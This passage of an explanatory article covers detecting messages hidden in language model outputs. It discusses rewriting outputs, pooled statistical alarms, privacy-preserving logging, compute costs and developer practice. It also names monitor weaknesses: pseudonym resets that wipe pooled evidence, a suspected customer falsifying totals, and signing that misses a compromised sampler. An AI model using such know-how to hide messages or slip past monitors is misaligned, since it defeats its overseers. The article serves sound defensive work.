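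The team could also rewrite the source's outputs. In experiments by Dimgba and Williams, automatically rewriting every text prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages hidden by synonym choice. Rewriting only the texts that a strict detector flagged prevented full recovery of just one. Using a more sensitive detector improved protection but also altered about a third of the clean responses. A pooled alarm could combine the advantages of both approaches, because the team would rewrite everything from a flagged source and nothing from the others. Dimgba and Williams didn't test this. Rewriting also suits explanations and chat replies better than code, where a small change of wording can break a program.

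### Privacy and computing costs

Storing this agent's logs costs little, but they contain customers' private work, which is the harder problem. If the monitor raises an alarm, the team can recheck the calibration and test fresh outputs without anyone reading the text. People should review the text only if those checks fail to explain the alarm.

Rinberg and colleagues propose counting suspicious tokens under a pseudonym for each user that changes after a short time window. Staff would look more closely only when a count exceeded a set limit. Changing the pseudonyms protects privacy but limits pooling. If they changed daily, an account with 100 outputs a day would have its evidence reset each night, when a payload had typically moved the account's average by only one standard error. A trusted machine could carry the running total over to the new pseudonym, but whoever controlled that machine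 could link the old pseudonym to the new one.

Developers and their business customers are already arguing about how much data safety monitoring requires. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that offering all customers "zero data retention" would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans. It later required 30 days of data retention for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing a system to find patterns of misuse across related interactions without keeping customers' data.

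Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's support page *Covered Models* describes a planned option, starting in autumn 2026, for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Pooled tests could work under such an arrangement because sums are easy to combine. Each customer's system could score its own outputs and send the developer only a count and a total score, which would be enough to test the weights across all customers. This would work poorly for testing a customer under suspicion, who could falsify the total.

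The computing needed for monitoring depends mainly on prompt length. Suppose a model reads tokens five times as fast as it writes them. Rescoring a 500-token answer to a 100-token question then takes about 23% of the computing needed to write it. An agent may read 20,000 tokens of code and earlier work before it writes 500, and rescoring that output alone takes about 91% of the computing needed to write it.

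The team can avoid much of this computing by scoring whole tasks. If the agent only adds to its context as it works, one pass over the finished transcript scores all 100 outputs of a task. That pass takes roughly twice as much computing as scoring one output from the middle of the task. With a correlation of 0.05, the 100 outputs provide as much evidence as about 17 independent ones, so the team gets about eight times as much evidence for the same computing. A smaller reference model would reduce the computing further, but its scores would be less accurate.

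### What have developers documented?

There appears to be no public record of a developer running pooled tests for hidden messages on a deployed language model. The closest documented practice is a prototype that Anthropic described in an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of model weights. While building it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The company's stated aim was to protect against attackers who modify a model after training. The update doesn't mention pooled statistics or hidden messages.

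Signing alone wouldn't expose every hidden message. A signature can show that nobody altered the text after signing, but it would still be valid if a compromised sampler had chosen the words beforehand. The bandwidth limits that Anthropic listed among its security measures in May 2025 don't test what the text contains.

Meeting two other goals on the roadmap would provide some of what a pooled monitor needs. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. By then, it also wants a system that can investigate attacks, starting with cyberattacks, by looking for patterns across many users and interactions.

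Rinberg and colleagues' scheme may also have been used in practice. In their acknowledgements, they thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing it "in real-world settings", but they don't name the organisation or report any results.

The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that nobody runs such tests. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and other developers have the same reason for secrecy. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI, Google or government testing institutes pool output statistics this way.
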